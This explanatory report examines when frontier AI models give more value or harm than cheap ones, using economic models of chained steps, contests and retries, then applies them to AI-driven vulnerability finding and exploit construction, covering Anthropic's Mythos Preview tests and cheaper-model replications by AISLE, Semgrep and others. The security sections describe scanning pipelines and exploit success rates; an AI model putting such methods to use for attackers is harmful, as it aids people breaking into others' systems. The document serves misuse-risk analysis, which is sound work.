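# Where the best AI models matter most, and what that means for misuse

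## What does it mean for a gain in capability to matter?

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots and coding agents, differ greatly in ability and price. How much the difference matters depends on the task. A cheap model will usually summarise an email as well as the best model, because there is little to get wrong. The same cheap model may fail entirely to build a working exploit (a program that takes advantage of a vulnerability, or flaw, in software). An exploit that nearly works doesn't break into anything, so a better model can determine whether someone gets a usable exploit at all.

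This matters for safety as well as for budgets. Security teams build exploits to show that a flaw is real and needs fixing, and criminals build them to break in. The few companies that make the best models have some say over who can build exploits if only those models can do the work, but much less if a cheap model can do it too.

### Terms

A *frontier model* is one of the most capable AI models at a given date, whether or not its developer has released it. The frontier is normally a group of models, and according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, the leading models are now nearly indistinguishable from one another. An *ordinary model* is a cheap, widely available model of middling ability at the same date.

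Both labels change over time. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) studies prices and usage on OpenRouter, an online marketplace where software developers buy access to hundreds of models. It finds that the price of a model as good as GPT-4, which led the field in 2023, fell about 1,000-fold in two years.

An *open-weight model* is one whose parameters (the numbers that training produces, also called weights) anyone can download, run and alter. Its developer cannot withdraw it or enforce its safeguards. Any company with enough computing power can sell access to it. In late 2025, Demirer and colleagues counted 14 open-weight models that were each available from at least ten hosting companies. The term refers to who controls a model, not how good it is, and open-weight models range from ordinary to close to the frontier.

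An ability is *dual use* if it has both legitimate and harmful uses, as building exploits does. *Misuse* here means a person deliberately using a model to harm others. It doesn't include harm that a model causes through its own errors or aims.

*Uplift* and *frontier advantage* are easy to confuse because both describe a gain. Uplift is how much a model raises a person's chance of completing a task, compared with the tools they would otherwise have. Frontier advantage is the extra value or harm that comes from using a frontier model instead of an ordinary one. Suppose a fraudster writes a convincing message 60 times in 100 unaided, and 95 times in 100 with any model. Every model then gives an uplift of 35 percentage points, and the frontier advantage is zero. A safety test that compares people using the newest model with people using only a search engine measures uplift, so the result can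 be alarmingly high even if older models with the same ability have been on sale for years.

### Score, value and harm

A model's test score, the value of its output to the person who asked for it, and the harm a misuser can do with that output can change independently. Developers usually announce a new model with a list of test scores, and readers tend to take a higher score as a measure of how much more useful or dangerous the model is, even though it doesn't measure either directly.

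The table below shows this with invented numbers. An ordinary model scores 60 on a general test and a frontier model scores 70. Each makes 100 tries at three tasks.

| Task | Successes in 100 tries, ordinary model | Successes in 100 tries, frontier model | Value of one success to an honest user | Extra value from the frontier model | Harm from one success by a misuser | Extra harm from the frontier model |
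|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising an email | 99 | 99 | $0.10 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Writing a persuasive message to a stranger | 95 | 95 | $2 | $0 | $50 | $0 |
| Building a working exploit | 0 | 5 | $10,000 | $50,000 | $200,000 | $1,000,000 |

The arithmetic is simple. The extra value per try is the frontier model's chance of success, minus the ordinary model's chance, multiplied by what one success is worth. For harm, replace the worth of a success with the loss it causes to other people. The ten-point rise in score is the same in every row. It buys nothing in the email task, where there was no room left for improvement, and $50,000 in the exploit task, even though the frontier model still fails 95 times out of 100 there. (A test that reported only average success across many tasks would barely register those five exploits.)

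In the middle row, the harm is large, but the frontier model is no more dangerous than the other one. Fraudulent messages do $4,750 of damage for every 100 tries with either model, so keeping the frontier model away from fraudsters would not reduce the damage.

What a success is worth to the user also doesn't measure the harm it does, because the victims bear the loss, and a thief who gains a little may destroy a lot. The table leaves out how many people would try, how well their targets defend themselves, and whether the defenders have the same model and find the flaw first. If they do, the bottom row could represent a benefit rather than a harm, since a software company with five working exploits may repair five flaws.

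Prices show that a model's test score is only loosely related to its value. Demirer and colleagues compared the prices of 152 models with their scores on an index that combines eight tests of skills such as reasoning, coding and science. In their simplest estimate, each extra point on the index was associated with a price about 3.9% higher, or nearly 50% higher for ten points. Someone who only wants emails summarised would gain nothing by paying that premium. Yet the score alone accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in price (measured in logarithms), and models with almost the same score could differ in price a hundredfold. Some of that spread reflects speed, brand and whether the weights are open.

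They also warn that a rise in the index from 20 to 21 may not represent the same improvement in difficulty or usefulness as a rise from 60 to 61. Scores are still decent evidence that one model is more able than another, because the separate tests behind the index correlate strongly, so a model that does well on one tends to do well on the rest. Finding out how much the difference matters requires looking at the task.

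### Where the question comes from

In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei proposed that people talk about the "marginal returns to intelligence". Amodei is chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The phrase adapts a standard idea in economics, that the benefit of more of one input depends on how much there is of the others. Amodei's example is an air force, which needs both planes and pilots. Once the planes run out, hiring more pilots doesn't help much.

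Amodei treats intelligence as an input of the same kind and asks of any given job, "how much does being smarter help with this task, and on what timescale?" He expects the answer to vary by task and field, and rejects both the view that superior intelligence would transform everything almost at once and the view that it would add very little. The answer depends on limits such as the speed of experiments, missing data, unpredictability, human rules and the laws of physics. The question includes a timescale because some of these limits can eventually be overcome. Better tools can produce the missing data, for instance, so a gain in ability that doesn't help this year may help a lot later.

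The idea needs some adjusting before it fits misuse. Amodei had in mind a hypothetical AI, smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most fields, and was describing the good it might do. The question for misuse is smaller and more immediate: it compares two models that exist on the same day. And at least one of the limits works differently for criminals. Legal requirements slow down a drug company that wants to test a treatment on people, while someone who already intends to break the law will feel them less. So even within a single field, the returns to misuse could be higher than the returns to honest work. (They could also be lower, since a criminal has to hide and often works without a laboratory or colleagues.)

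Nohshad Shah made a commercial version of the argument in *The Frontier is Not for Everyone* (June 2026), predicting that the market for AI would split. Frontier models would stay highly valuable for a narrower set of firms, those with hard problems, their own data, research depth and the money for heavy computing. Much of the rest of the economy would settle for cheaper models that are "good enough". Shah says firms would not abandon the frontier, only that it "may become less universal than the current narrative implies".

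Shah's note is mostly about inflation, oil and interest rates, although its title suggests a piece about AI. Shah discusses the split in the AI market in part of one long paragraph, to support a point about share prices: if most businesses don't need the best models, AI companies may not earn the revenue that investors expect. Shah makes no claim about misuse, or about which tasks a weaker model would fail at.

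*Tokenomics* (Flight, 2026), a companion note that Citadel Securities published three days earlier, gives the fuller reasoning. It argues that high running costs push users away from frontier models wherever the extra ability doesn't pay for itself. The evidence was thin. A usage-weighted index of AI model prices had recently fallen, which Flight said "may reflect" a move to cheaper models, but the index also falls when sellers cut their prices.

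Citadel Securities has reasons to favor the idea of a frontier for the few. Fortune (2026) describes it as Ken Griffin's market-making giant, which means it makes money by standing ready to buy and sell securities. The institutions it trades with read its notes, and according to its disclaimer, Shah's note is for those clients only and is not investment research. The firm also belongs to the small group of heavy users that Shah describes. According to a brief news summary, AllMind's *Citadel's Esposito Sees Costs of AI Alongside Trading Benefits*, it reports strong returns on its own AI spending and sees high computing costs as an obstacle for would-be rivals. The idea may still be right, but the note is best read as a forecast by an interested party, and we would need separate evidence to show that trading itself rewards the best model.

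By August, Flight's view had changed slightly. *Elastic Expectations* (2026) reported that falling prices seemed to be raising total spending on AI, the opposite of what Flight had feared in the June notes. Flight still thought that existing models were good enough for a meaningful share of the work people give to AI, and that the price to watch is the cost of finishing a useful piece of work.

### How much use goes to cheaper models

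Purchasing records offer a rough check. In September Roytburg (2026), in *The latest ‘crack in the thesis’ for the trillion-dollar AI boom*, set Citadel's claim beside new data from Ramp, a corporate spending platform that can see what its American business customers pay for. The data are in Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2*. In early September 2026 frontier models took 45% of the tokens those businesses bought, down from a peak of 53% in August. (A token is a short chunk of text, and the unit in which developers bill for use.) **So about 55% of business use, measured in tokens, went to models below the frontier.**

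Ramp counts all of Anthropic's Opus and Fable lines and OpenAI's Sol line as frontier. A stricter definition gives a much higher figure for cheaper models. The venture capitalist Tomasz Tunguz counted only models scoring within 10% of the week's best, and found that about 84% of the tokens going to OpenRouter's most popular models between November 2025 and May 2026 went to models outside that group. But OpenRouter's figures omit everything customers buy directly from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, including a lot of frontier use. Ramp's number is the better guide to American business, though it doesn't cover consumers or other countries.

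Some of that 55% reflects a wish to save money more than a judgement that the cheaper model is just as good. Ramp has heard from companies that set a cheaper model as the default for all staff. But the pattern across tasks suggests that users choose with some care. In late 2025, the best available model scored above 0.7 on the index that Demirer and colleagues used (scaled here from 0 to 1). The models people actually used averaged 0.51 for programming, 0.47 for science, 0.37 for trivia and 0.32 for translation. Even programmers mostly used models well below the frontier. Two of the paper's four authors work at Microsoft and one is affiliated with Amazon, both of which sell access to many models. The data are also a year old, and the leading models change every few months.

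Frontier models account for a larger share of spending than of volume. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) reports that by October 2026 they took 69.5% of what Ramp's customers spent on AI. The two Ramp figures are a month apart and the later one includes a newer OpenAI model, Astra, but together they imply that businesses pay two to three times as much per token for frontier models as for others. They wouldn't keep doing that if they saw no difference. AI spending is also very concentrated. Kharazian, Ramp's lead economist, puts the median firm's AI bill at about $16 per employee per month and that of the top 1% of firms at about $10,200. That is roughly the split Shah predicted, although these bills cover all AI spending and not only frontier models.

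We cannot tell from sales records where the harm is. An attacker who needs one working exploit might use fewer tokens in a month than a customer service department uses in an hour, too few to noticeably change any average. If the commercial value of the best models comes from a small number of hard tasks, the danger may also come from hard tasks that need those models, which a handful of companies still control. The danger may also be spread across cheap models that anyone can download, as with the fraudulent messages in the table. Is the risk of misuse concentrated in the most capable models? If it is, even partly, can developers and governments use that fact to decide which models need stronger safeguards and who should be allowed to use them?

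## Why do some tasks reward the best model far more than an ordinary one?

Suppose one model gets a small task right 90% of the time and another gets it right 99% of the time. They look fairly close when tested on single tasks. But on a job made up of twenty such tasks, where any mistake ruins the result, the weaker model succeeds about one time in eight and the stronger one about four times in five.

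A small lead in model quality becomes a larger advantage in tasks that require a chain of steps, in contests, and in searches where one success makes up for many failures. Other factors reduce this advantage, above all cheap retries, and they are often strong enough to make a cheap model the better buy even for difficult work.

### Chains of steps

If a model has probability p of getting each of n steps right, and the steps are independent, it gets all n right with probability pⁿ.

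| Chance of getting one step right | Chance of completing 20 steps | Chance of completing 100 steps | Length of chain it completes half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 12% | 0.003% | about 7 steps |
| 95% | 36% | 0.6% | about 14 steps |
| 99% | 82% | 37% | about 69 steps |
| 99.9% | 98% | 90% | about 693 steps |

The last column uses a formula from *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025). If a model gets each step right with probability p, it can complete chains of up to about ln(s)/ln(p) steps with probability s, which is one half here. Raising accuracy from 99% to 99.9% lets the model handle chains ten times as long, even though its score on single steps rises by less than a point and progress seems to be running out.

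*The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (Kremer, 1993) is named after the seals whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger, which had thousands of other parts. In Kremer's model, a firm's output is proportional to q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ, where each q is the share of the product's value that survives one worker's task. Because the terms multiply, small differences in skill produce large differences in output. Kremer used this to help explain why wages differ so much between rich and poor countries.

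Multiplication also makes skill at one step worth most when the other steps already work well. If one step in a twenty-step process improves from 90% to 99%, the improvement adds 7.4% of the product's full value when the other nineteen steps are at 99%, but 1.2% when they are at 90%. Gans and Goldfarb extend this to machines in *O-Ring Automation*, arguing that automating one task changes the return to automating the others. The best model should therefore be worth more to a competent team than to a beginner who will probably get another step wrong.

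Software work offers a fairly direct test. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) used the histories of real open-source projects to build 280 chains of twenty consecutive requests to change the code. Ten coding agents worked through the chains without being told whether their changes had passed a set of hidden tests. The agents completed 95% of requests taken one at a time, but only 51% of the chains, where completing a chain meant that the software passed every test at the end.

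The formula predicts that an agent with a 95% success rate per step will complete 36% of twenty-step chains. That is close to the 39% of chains in which the agents got every request working at its own step and nothing broke later. In another 12%, something went wrong but the agents had repaired it by the end, which brings the total to 51%. Small leads on single requests did grow over whole chains. Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded on 96.5% of single requests that started from human-written code and Claude Fable 5 on 95.1%, but over whole chains they scored 67% and 52%.

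Real steps aren't independent, though. In these chains, a request that started from broken code failed about twice as often as one that started from working code. Sinha and colleagues found a similar pattern in a much simpler task. They gave models a list of words with a number attached to each and asked them to keep a running total as words came in, which required no planning or outside knowledge. Most models got the first step right almost every time, but even the best of them had made a mistake in more than half of its runs within 15 turns. When the researchers planted errors in the conversation, later errors became more likely. Models that reason at length before answering didn't show this effect.

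Evidence from more varied work suggests the opposite. Ord (2025) proposed in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* that an agent runs a constant risk of failing for every minute a human would need for the task. This is the chain formula with minutes in place of steps. Hamilton (2026) refitted the same data, from METR, an organisation that tests AI agents, using a curve that lets the risk change over time. For every model, the risk fell as the task went on. Ord accepted the correction in February 2026 in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*.

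The older and revised views differ greatly for long tasks. Let h be the task length at which an agent succeeds half the time. Its chance of success on a task of length t is 0.5 raised to the power (t/h)^κ, where κ is 1 on the older view and about 0.6 for most models on the revised one. For a task ten times as long as h, the older view gives a 0.1% chance of success and the revised view about 6%. Weak models therefore do better on long tasks than pⁿ predicts. They still trail more capable models, which Hamilton found have a lower failure rate throughout. METR's longer tasks also tend to be harder, so it is difficult to say how much of the pattern is due to length.

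Chains can also make the reward for a better model increase in jumps. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, model a firm that hands several neighbouring steps to AI and has a person check only the final output. The check takes the same amount of work however many steps come before it, so adding a step saves labor but lowers the odds that the whole block is right. While the AI is unreliable, a slightly better version changes almost nothing, but once it passes a certain level of reliability, handing over the entire block becomes worthwhile.

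### Contests

In a contest, a slightly better result can be enough to win. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) names trading, law and entertainment as fields where a slight lead can bring outsized rewards. A slightly faster trader can take a mispriced share before anyone else. Lawyers have to beat the opposing argument, and performers compete for a fixed amount of attention.

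How much a lead is worth depends on luck. Suppose two rivals compete for $1 million, and each one's result is their ability plus a random amount with standard deviation σ, a measure of how widely luck varies. A rival who leads by d wins with probability Φ(d/(σ√2)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Take a lead of one point:

- If σ is a tenth of a point, the better rival wins practically every time. Compared with an even contest, the lead is worth about $500,000.
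- If σ is one point, the better rival wins 76% of the time, and the lead is worth about $260,000.
- If σ is ten points, the figures are 53% and $28,000.

The rival's choice of model matters as well. If both sides buy the frontier model, they are back to an even contest and both have paid for it. A frontier model helps in a contest only as long as the other side lacks an equally good one, and with several leading models now nearly indistinguishable, that requires either exclusive access or a rival who hasn't bothered to upgrade. Each side may still feel compelled to pay, since the one that doesn't will lose. High spending in a contest is therefore weak evidence that better models are producing anything of value to the rest of the world. (They might be. Pilz and colleagues note that these markets can also grow as models improve.)

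The economist Sherwin Rosen described a related effect in 1981 to explain why a few performers earn much more than others who are almost as good. The Minneapolis Fed's *Perfectly Competitive Superstars* explains that his theory has two conditions. The first is that lesser talent is a poor substitute for greater talent. In Rosen's words, a succession of mediocre singers "does not add up to a single outstanding performance". The second is that technology lets very few sellers serve an entire market, as the phonograph did for singers. AI models easily meet the second condition because a developer can run many copies of the same model, but whether they meet the first depends on the task.

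### Searches for rare finds

Some work is worth doing even when nearly every attempt fails, because one success is enough. Someone looking for a proof, a drug candidate or a software flaw can throw away a thousand bad attempts. If each independent attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

Suppose a frontier model has a 1% chance of succeeding on each try and an ordinary model has a 0.01% chance. Their average scores differ by less than one percentage point, but over 100 tries the frontier model has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once, and the ordinary model has a 1% chance. When both chances per try are small, their ratio matters more than their difference. The frontier model's advantage fades when success is common. If the ordinary model succeeds on 10% of tries and the frontier model on 50%, both will almost certainly succeed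 at least once in 100 tries.

Tests can easily miss an ability like this. If a model succeeds once in 1,000 tries, a safety team that gives it ten tries will see no successes 99% of the time. Someone with the budget for several thousand tries will probably get one. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) treats this as a forecasting problem for companies and regulators. Repeated attempts can raise success on some hard tasks to nearly 100%, but running that many on every task is often too expensive, so evaluators have to extrapolate from fewer.

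### Retries and price

In Kremer's theory, quantity can't make up for quality within a chain of tasks, so two mediocre chefs can't replace one good one. An AI model differs from a chef in this respect because, when a run fails on a task with no lasting side effects, the user can discard it and start the same model again.

The model that gets 90% of steps right completes a twenty-step task 12% of the time. With ten independent tries and a reliable check to pick out a success, it succeeds about 73% of the time. With fourteen tries, its success rate exceeds the 82% that the 99% model achieves in one try.

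*Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) found a similar pattern in tasks that involve typing commands into a computer, such as configuring systems and repairing software. On one set of tasks, Tmax-9B, a model small enough to run on a consumer device, solved 55% on the first try, against 73% for the much larger GLM-5.2. With 32 tries, Tmax-9B solved 84%. On a harder set, 32 tries only brought it level with GLM-5.2's single-try score of about 62%. This comparison somewhat understates the small model's distance from the best systems, which reached 87% on the harder benchmark's leaderboard. The researchers chose GLM-5.2 because its open weights let them run every model under identical conditions.

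The price per run determines how many attempts a budget allows. If a budget buys 1,000 runs of a frontier model, and each run has a 0.1% chance of success, at least one run will succeed about 63% of the time. The same budget buys 40,000 runs of a model that is 40 times cheaper, which has the same overall chance of success if each run succeeds one time in 40,000. If the cheaper model succeeds once in 10,000 runs, a tenth of the frontier model's rate, its overall chance is 98% and it is clearly the better choice. At one in 100,000, its overall chance is only 33%.

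Siraj and Barbati (2026), in *When Is Smaller Greener?*, combine price with chained steps. If a model uses r units of some resource per step, a finished task of L steps costs on average rL/pᴸ, counting the failed attempts. The cheaper model (a) then beats the more reliable one (b) only on tasks shorter than

L\* = ln(r_b/r_a) / ln(p_b/p_a).

Suppose a cheap model gets each step of a task right 95% of the time, and a model that costs 40 times as much gets each step right 99% of the time. The cheap model then costs more per finished task once tasks are longer than about 89 steps, however many retries it gets. If the better model costs only two and a half times as much, roughly what Ramp's spending figures implied for business use, the threshold is about 22 steps.

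Siraj and Barbati tried the formula on 15 open-weight models, measuring electricity instead of money, in two artificial office tasks of up to 150 steps. The predictions fell within the margin of error for 72 of the 88 crossovers they observed. But they made the predictions from the same runs, so this shows that the formula describes the data well, not yet that it can forecast. The kind of task mattered a lot. The largest model was never the most efficient at keeping a running total, at any length, but it became the most efficient at carrying out a customer's requests with software tools at about 50 to 60 steps.

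A user can also check the work along the way. Suppose the 90% model and the 99% model again attempt a twenty-step task. If the user can check only the finished product, the 90% model needs about 164 steps of work per success and the 99% model about 24. If the user can check each step and repeat only the ones that fail, the models need about 22 and 20, so nearly all of the frontier advantage disappears. The advantage depends on the number of steps between reliable checks, which may be far smaller than the number in the whole job.

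### When retries don't help

All of this assumes that tries are independent, but a model that misunderstands a problem will tend to misunderstand it again. *UpSkill* (2026) gives a rough correction. If the correlation between tries is ρ, then k tries are worth only about k/(1 + (k − 1)ρ) independent ones. With a correlation of 0.3, ten tries are worth fewer than three, and the 73% in the earlier example falls to about 30%. Under this formula, no number of tries is worth more than 1/ρ independent ones, so with a correlation of just 0.01, the 40,000 cheap runs would be worth about 100. The rule is crude, but it shows that even a slight correlation can remove most of the benefit of a very large number of tries.

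Switching to a different model may not fix this. In Cuadron and Gupta's experiment, all ten models failed at the first attempt on 16% of the chains, and all ten succeeded on another 16%. If the models had failed independently, fewer than one chain would have fallen into either group.

Difficulty has a similar effect across a batch of problems. Early tries solve the easy ones, so the problems that remain are harder. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) shows that if the batch contains enough very hard problems, the share still unsolved after k tries shrinks only as a power law, k^−α, where α depends on the mix of difficulties. If α were 0.5, halving the unsolved share would take four times as many tries, and cutting it to a quarter would take sixteen times as many.

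More tries don't help a weak model if its chance of success is zero. Suvarna and colleagues report one task that GLM-5.2 solved in 26 of 32 tries and a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, solved in none. When asked beforehand, both models estimated their own chance of success at 88%. Thirty-two failures don't prove that the task is impossible for the small model, since a model with a 5% chance of success on each try would fail all 32 about one time in five. It can be hard to tell an impossible task from one that would take a few hundred more tries, so someone deciding whether to pay for more runs has to guess.

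Giving a weaker model more tries also helps little without a reliable way to pick out the right answer. In *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), a small model took 10,000 tries at each of a set of mathematics problems, and at least one answer was right for 98% of them. Automatic methods for choosing an answer, such as taking the most common one, chose the right answer for only about 41% of the problems, and they did almost as well with 100 tries.

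Models can't yet reliably judge the kind of work they do themselves. When Cuadron and Gupta asked models whether finished code was correct, the models were right 53% of the time. Better models are better judges. Suvarna and colleagues had models choose from 32 attempts by Qwen3.5-9B. A random choice was right 42% of the time, small models' choices 54% to 55%, and GLM-5.2's choice 65%. A perfect judge would have been right 85% of the time. These results suggest using a cheap model to make the attempts and a frontier model to choose among them, in which case frontier models would keep some of their advantage as judges.

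The cost of checking results can change which model is cheaper per success. If a run costs c, a check costs v and a run succeeds with probability P, the average cost of a success is (c + v)/P. Suppose a cheap model costs $1 per run and succeeds 1% of the time, while a frontier model costs $40 per run and succeeds 20% of the time. If checking is free, a success costs $100 with the cheap model and $200 with the frontier model. If each check costs $50, because a person has to read the result or run an experiment, a success costs $5,100 with the cheap model and $450 with the frontier model.

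Some actions allow no retry, such as a payment that the sender can't recall. Siraj and Barbati calculate that if the user gets one attempt and demands a 90% chance of success, a model that gets 95% of steps right is acceptable for tasks of up to two steps, and one that gets 99% right for tasks of up to ten. For longer tasks, the user needs a still more reliable model or a person to confirm the risky steps.

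### Ceilings and bottlenecks

Once an ordinary model is good enough for a task, a better one adds no value. Pilz and colleagues call this a performance ceiling. Software has read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so there is little left to gain. The way a model is used can also create a ceiling. A voice-controlled device that responds to a fixed set of commands doesn't benefit from understanding rarer words. As leading developers approach a ceiling, the developers behind them catch up.

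However, models with little room to improve on single steps may still have room to improve on the whole job. Over 100 unchecked steps, a model that gets each step right 99% of the time has about a 37% chance of making no errors, while one that is right 99.9% of the time has about a 90% chance, even though most buyers would treat the two scores as the same.

Bottlenecks are different because the model could still do better, but something else limits how fast the work gets done. Suppose a project takes 100 days, 20 of thinking and 80 of waiting for experiments. An ordinary model that halves the thinking time cuts the project to 90 days. A frontier model that does the thinking ten times as fast cuts it to 82, and an infinitely fast one would cut it to 80. Amodei had these limits in mind when he asked how much being smarter helps.

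*Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) makes a similar argument about whole economies, where tasks that machines can't yet do well act as weak links that limit growth. According to a summary from Princeton (2026), the paper attributes around half of past economic growth to automation, but finds that automation can also create bottlenecks and spread capital thin. The paper is a preliminary draft about national output, so it supports the general mechanism but doesn't show how much any particular job would gain.

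An earlier economic model, *Intermediate Goods, Weak Links, and Superstars*, helps explain why the outcome sometimes depends on the worst part and sometimes on the best. When inputs depend on each other, as in a production chain, a problem with any one of them reduces total output. For example, a drug that needs a laboratory, a permit and a good idea is held back by whichever is missing. The most productive suppliers matter much more than the rest when buyers can easily replace one product with another. If there are ten competing ideas for the same drug, the result depends on the best one.

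Better judgement can sometimes get around a bottleneck. If the 80 days of waiting came from eight ten-day experiments, a model that chose them well enough to need only five would save 30 days, more than the project's entire thinking time. It is then more useful to know how many experiments could be avoided by choosing well than how long each one takes.

### Four questions for any domain

These mechanisms suggest four questions to ask about a field such as security, trading or biology before looking at how well any model scores in it.

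1. **Is the payoff relative?** If people are paid for beating someone else, find out how much luck is involved and which models the rivals have.
2. **Are the steps chained?** Count the steps between reliable checks, and find out whether a mistake ruins the result or can be repaired later.
3. **Is success cheap to check?** If so, compare the models' chances per try with their prices. A cheap model can win this comparison, unless its chance is close to zero or its tries all fail in the same way.
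4. **Does something other than intelligence set the pace?** Look for experiments, permits, materials or physical skill, and ask whether a better model would reduce the need for them or just wait for them faster.

A long chain of steps favors the best model, but if the final result is easy to test, a weaker model can keep trying. Which effect is larger depends on the actual reliabilities and prices. The best model's advantage can also differ between two people doing the same work. A company can test its product openly and as often as it likes. Someone who has to stay hidden may have no safe way to test anything and may get only one attempt, so reliability matters more to them. But if a misuser can practise in private at no risk, a cheap model and a lot of patience may be enough.

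## Does computer security reward the best model?

Breaking into a computer takes several skills, and a model can be good at one but poor at another. Cheap models can now find some flaws that experts overlooked for decades. Turning a flaw into a working exploit is much harder, and for most of 2026 only a few of the best models could do it against well-defended software.

In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Stanislav Fort, the founder of the security company AISLE, divides the work into five stages:

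- *Scanning* means going through a large body of code and choosing which parts deserve a close look.
- *Detection* means spotting what is wrong with a given piece of code.
- *Triage* means telling real flaws from false alarms and judging how serious each one is.
- *Patching* means repairing the flaw without breaking anything else.
- *Exploit construction* means turning the flaw into a working attack.

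Defenders need the first four stages and sometimes the fifth. Attackers don't need to patch anything, and they can skip searching for flaws by waiting for a software maker to publish a patch, which shows where the flaw was.

### What Anthropic reported in April 2026

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, and gave access only to selected companies and open-source developers. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) describes how the company tested the model. Testers put a program and its source code in an environment cut off from the internet and gave the model a prompt of about a paragraph asking it to find a vulnerability. The model first ranked the program's files by how likely each was to contain a vulnerability. Many copies then worked in parallel on different files, reading the code and running the program to test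 their guesses. Another copy read their reports and filtered out those that were wrong or trivial.

This turned up zero-days (previously unreported flaws) in every major operating system and web browser. The oldest was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and would have let an attacker crash machines over a network. Anthropic's thousand runs through OpenBSD cost less than $20,000 in total and also produced several dozen other findings. The run that found the old flaw cost under $50, but nobody could have known beforehand which run that would be.

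The bigger change was in exploits. Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model, found a set of flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine, the part of the browser that runs code from websites. It turned them into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts. When Anthropic repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, the model produced 181.

In a second test, Anthropic ran its models once on each of about 7,000 entry points into open-source software and graded the worst crash they could cause, from level 1 (a basic crash) to level 5 (full control of what the program does next). Mythos Preview caused 595 crashes at the two lowest levels, two to four times as many as the earlier models. It reached level 5 ten times, while none of the earlier models reached it. We would expect chained work to produce a lead that grows at each step.

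Mythos Preview found flaws in the Linux kernel (the core of the operating system) that an attacker could trigger from another machine, but after several thousand scans it couldn't exploit any of them, because Linux has several layers of defense. When it started with an ordinary user's account on the machine, it took full control in nearly a dozen cases by combining two, three or four flaws.

The announcement compared Mythos Preview only with Anthropic's own models. Software makers had fixed less than 1% of the flaws, so outsiders could check very few of them. Anthropic also sells access to Claude and stands to gain if customers believe its newest model can do what others can't.

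### Can cheap models find the same flaws?

AISLE has the opposite interest. The system it sells for finding and repairing flaws runs on widely available models, so it gains if customers believe they don't need Mythos. Within two days of the announcement, Fort had extracted the code containing two of the flaws that Anthropic publicised and shown each piece to eight small or cheap models.

Fort also gave the models hints. For a flaw in FreeBSD, another free operating system, Fort told them that the relevant data came from the network. For the OpenBSD flaw, the prompt pointed to the kind of arithmetic behind it. All eight models found the FreeBSD flaw, including one that costs $0.11 per million tokens. Only one, GPT-OSS-120b, fully recovered the OpenBSD flaw. Kimi K2 recovered part of it, and Qwen3 32B classified the code as secure.

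A reader then pointed out that one of the small models also reported a flaw in the *repaired* FreeBSD code. Fort ran six models three times on each version. They flagged the flawed code in all 18 runs, but also flagged the repaired code in 12 of 18. Only GPT-OSS-120b was right every time. A model that calls all code flawed would pass the original test, so the eight-out-of-eight result is weaker evidence than it looks.

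Semgrep, which sells code-scanning software, ran a harder version of the test in *Needles and haystacks* (2026). It gave five models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, the whole file that contained each flaw and asked them to find the vulnerability. Each model had eight tries per flaw, and none gave a fully correct answer. GPT-5.4 came closest on FreeBSD, naming the right function and part of the mechanism in two of its eight tries.

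When Semgrep showed the models only the relevant function, the three leading closed models recognised the FreeBSD flaw every time, and the open-source Qwen 3.6-plus did so in seven of eight tries. The OpenBSD flaw remained hard. Opus 4.6 and Qwen each gave one complete answer in eight tries, and Gemini 3.1 Pro missed it every time.

Semgrep's test is closer to what Anthropic did, but still not equivalent. If a model finds a flaw one time in a hundred, eight tries will miss it 92% of the time, and Anthropic used a thousand runs on OpenBSD. Other testers had more success with public models. In Vidoc Security's *We reproduced Anthropic's Mythos findings with public models*, both Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 found the FreeBSD flaw and Opus 4.6 found the OpenBSD one, for less than $30 per file. So the public models of early 2026 could find both flaws, but how often they did depended heavily on the set-up.

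In *System Over Model*, Fort answered the complaint about hints with a deliberately simple scanner. A cheap model writes notes on a file, uses them to search the file for flaws, and then reviews each finding several times to remove false alarms. With this scanner, six models given the whole FreeBSD file found the flaw in 13 of 18 runs and wrongly flagged the repaired version in only one of 18. GPT-OSS-20b, which had flagged the repaired code every time in the earlier test, never flagged it in this one. This is good evidence that software around a model can make up for some of its weaknesses.

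Fort then ran the scanner on the entire FreeBSD kernel, about 35,000 files, using GPT-5.4-nano, the cheapest model OpenAI offered. Hundreds of findings passed the automatic review. Fort checked the top 30 to 40 with coding assistants and found several real bugs, and a FreeBSD maintainer quickly confirmed one of them. All the scanning that weekend cost less than $100, not counting reviewers' time. But the scanner reliably detected only a handful of the flaws that AISLE's full system had earlier found in OpenSSL, the software that encrypts much of the web. Fort also didn't report finding the OpenBSD flaw this way.

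The strongest evidence for AISLE comes from curl, a tool for transferring data that runs on billions of devices. Mythos reported five vulnerabilities in curl as confirmed. As Fort recounts in *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE*, curl's maintainers accepted one, of low severity. Of the others, three were false alarms and one was an ordinary bug. Daniel Stenberg, curl's creator, called the hype around the model "primarily marketing". Fort says that after the maintainers fixed what Mythos had found, AISLE scanned the code and found six more vulnerabilities, which the maintainers confirmed.

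Mythos missed those six real flaws in curl, but a small model alone might have missed them too, since AISLE used its full system, which it had been running on curl since 2025. Stenberg's team had already used several AI scanners, so few easy flaws remained for Mythos to find. And we can't know from one scan by each side what a second Mythos scan would have found.

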